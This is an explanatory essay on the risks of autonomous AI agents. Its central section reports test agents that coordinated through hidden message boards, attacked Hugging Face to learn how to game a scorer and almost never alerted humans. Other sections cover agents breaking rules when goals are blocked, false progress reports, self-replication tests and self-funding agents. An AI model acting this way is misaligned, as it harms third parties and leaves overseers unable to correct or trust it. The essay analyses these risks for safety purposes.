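The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a minor fault, and the company recovered its data. A similar mistake could do lasting damage elsewhere. Suppose an agent that buys medicines for a large group of hospitals misreads a year's demand and cancels the contract for a rarely used antidote. The only manufacturer then closes its production line, which takes 18 months to reopen. The cancellation is legal and appears in the agent's accounts as a saving.

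For a mistaken plan to end in catastrophe, the agent must have authority over something hard to replace, hold a false belief when it acts, and face no enforced delay in which somebody could object. The size of the harm depends mainly on what the agent controls. A longer run raises the chance of harm because the agent has more opportunities to cause it. An agent that takes eight irreversible actions a day, as in the earlier estimate from Anthropic's data, takes about 2,900 a year. If one in 100,000 of these did severe damage (an invented figure), a single agent would have roughly a 3% chance of causing such damage within a year, and a thousand agents would cause about 29 incidents that year.

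Most irreversible acts, such as sending an email about a late delivery, are harmless, so an operator needs to delay or double-check only the few that could do harm.

### When honest means run out

An agent that can't reach its goal by permitted means may look for others. To cause harm this way, it has to recognise that it is failing, find a harmful method it can use, and treat the goal as more important than the rules. The Qwen agent that invoiced strangers did all of this on a small scale.

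More capable agents can take more harmful actions. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 122 cyber test runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside their instructions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

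### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious documented case also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

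Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answers without completing the tasks. But a paper about the test had led them to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

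This conclusion rests partly on a model's classification of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled the main motive as learning about the scorer for around 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for around 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate.

The agents spent days on elaborate and harmful work to get around a check they wrongly believed OpenAI had included in the scorer. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

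The agents did correct some other false beliefs. One agent predicted that many agents' working environments would soon restart, and others quickly rejected the theory when the time passed without a restart. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent normally had to submit its work and end its run to find out. Some agents gave up their own runs to gather evidence for the group, but the group never learned the truth in the period METR studied. A business can have the same difficulty when the only decisive test of its plan might force the business to close.

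Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The incident shows that agents with a blocked goal can cooperate for days on conduct that their instructions don't allow, and that a shared false belief can drive it. That doesn't mean an agent running a shop would do the same, because these agents had a bounded test to pass, no money to earn, and a task that already consisted of breaking into software. They also had no year of accumulated notes and no slow market feedback. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, though we don't know how many of them had impossible tasks or could have found it. The closest parallel in business would be an agent with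 strong hacking skills, an unreachable profit target, and no one it could tell that the target was unreachable.

### An agent that pays for itself

Cutting off an agent's funding wouldn't stop it if it earned enough to rent its own computers and could copy itself to new ones. METR calls the uncontrolled spread of such agents "rogue replication".

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers four groups of abilities that an agent would need to keep a copy of itself running outside its developer's control. The agent has to obtain resources such as money, copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control, get the copy running on other computers, and keep it there for a long time. The tests consist of 86 tasks in 20 families. The five models tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had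 trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the institute's latest available figures, covering models released up to October 2025. Success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks. This standard is lenient, because an agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time.

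Passing each stage separately also doesn't prove that an agent can complete them all in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four in one attempt only 13% of the time, though it could often retry, which might raise the real chance. The institute found the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments, and saw no evidence of models trying to replicate on their own initiative. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get access to new computers and keep it. These results are more than a year old and predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

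Some people are trying to build self-funding agents. In February 2026, the company Conway Research released *Automaton*, open-source software that it describes as the first AI able to "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve" without a human. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, explains that the software regularly checks the balance in the agent's digital wallet, and that the agent stops running if it can't pay for its computing.

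Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, says that thousands of these agents are already running and trying to earn money from prediction markets and software subscriptions. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, mentions agents using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes but gives no evidence of profit. Wen argues that it is safer to develop such agents openly than in private. Openness does make them easier to study, but also easier to copy.

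The agents may be less independent than the description suggests. An article on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX says they rely on a closed platform owned by Conway for computing, payments and access to language models. If so, either Conway or the companies that supply the models could stop them. To escape that control, an agent would need its own copy of a capable model and several independent places to run it.

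In *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, samiopenlife (2026) writes as an AI agent trying to support itself and asks readers to help close the gap between its costs and its earnings. Nobody has verified the figures or established how much a person contributed. If the figures are correct, the agent cost $30 a day and earned 63 cents a day, about 2% of its costs.

With results like that, an agent makes matters worse by copying itself, because the money that kept one copy running for 79 days would keep ten running for eight. A population of self-funding agents can grow only if each copy sets up, on average, more than one successor before it runs out of money or somebody shuts it down. A plan that loses money therefore limits its own spread. Only profitable plans could spread, including any that profit from fraud, and there would be no overseer to tell the fraudulent ones from the honest ones.

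An agent might also spread without earning anything. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on them. It wouldn't need income, because its victims would pay for the computing. Because researchers built it, the prototype shows that this is technically possible but not that any agent would choose to do it. Still, agents' poor business results are only partly reassuring.

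### Do failures give enough warning?

The record of agent-run ventures gives reasonable grounds for optimism. Mistaken plans used up money, victims complained, and websites blocked automated visitors. Banks and cloud providers also ask for identification. All of this slows a failing agent and gives people time to learn from small failures before trusting agents with larger ventures.

Friction may decline, however. Pion gives agents bank accounts, and Conway's purpose is to let them pay without human authorisation. A failure also helps only if somebody sees it, survives it and fixes the cause. Suppose that one failure in a hundred is a disaster and the rest are minor, and that operators fix the cause after noticing k minor failures. If they notice a fraction v of these, and s is the share of failures that are disasters, the chance that a disaster comes before the fix is

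1 − (v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + s))ᵏ

The table uses s = 0.01 and k = 3, which are invented figures.

| Share of minor failures that operators notice | Chance of a disaster before the fix |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 5% | 42% |

Hidden failures are therefore much more dangerous than frequent ones. In this example, operators who see half of the minor failures learn almost as safely as those who see all of them, but operators who see only one in twenty run a very large risk. An agent that reports false progress or fails to report gaps lowers v, as does a company that keeps its incidents secret.

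The calculation also assumes that the fix works, which it may not. According to Greenblatt, agents at OpenAI had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, repaired a weakness and wiped the messages, then restarted its experiments on 7 July. METR found that within about a day agents were leaving messages for one another again, using a different method, and the attack on Hugging Face followed three days later.

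The attack ended without a catastrophe, partly through luck. Most of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

People have since learned from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave outside investigators the agents' reasoning and let them return twice for more data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation ended, relayed OpenAI's statement that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The investigation changed that account, finding that the agents were trying to understand the scorer. A company that believed the earlier account might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would have done little to stop the agents. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically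 and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. An operator of a hundred shops could likewise log its failed plans and investigate the most serious ones.

People can learn from small failures about errors that recur at different scales, such as bad orders or careless deletions. Small failures give less warning about the thousand shops that share an error, because each shop may do well until they all fail together. The antidote contract might also be the first irreversible mistake anybody sees. Operators need limits in place for dangers like these before the first failure.

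### Losing influence through success

These dangers all involve something going wrong, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future through ventures that succeed.

They argue that economies serve people because businesses need them as customers and workers. Households account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and pay for work makes up about 60% of national income. This lets people influence businesses by buying elsewhere, striking or quitting. If AI systems did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would most people's spending and bargaining power. Governments that drew their taxes from AI profits would also depend less on their citizens.

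Competition would push firms to give AI more control. Firms that kept strict human oversight would decide more slowly and have higher costs, so they would lose business to firms that didn't. Suppose that shops without oversight start with a tenth of all sales and their sales grow by 10% a year, while sales at supervised shops grow by 5%. After 50 years, the unsupervised shops would have just over half of the market. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, though each owner might have had a sound business reason for removing oversight.

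Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path to absolute disempowerment, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, because no single agent or event causes the harm.

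The weakest step at present is the assumption that AI will outcompete people almost everywhere. Agents can't reliably run a café at a profit, so they aren't in a position to displace café owners. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* connects Automaton with gradual disempowerment, but an agent that can't pay its own bills doesn't take economic influence from anyone. The argument would be much stronger if agents began making steady profits without hidden human help.

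Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to have trouble resisting, because firms made rich by AI could use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, and that technologies have often changed course as a result. California's limits on automated dismissals and the state laws against AI personhood are small examples of such opposition. But Jedlička also thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could cause the most serious disruption.

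His objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but people have to notice a problem before they can oppose it. Under relative disempowerment, the economy grows and most people live well, so there may be no obvious moment to object. Checks on individual ventures would also miss the problem, because each agent is meeting its target, customers are buying, and the overseer is satisfied with the profit. The mistake, if it is one, is the combined effect of thousands of plans that each work, and preventing it would be a task for governments and voters more than for any operator.
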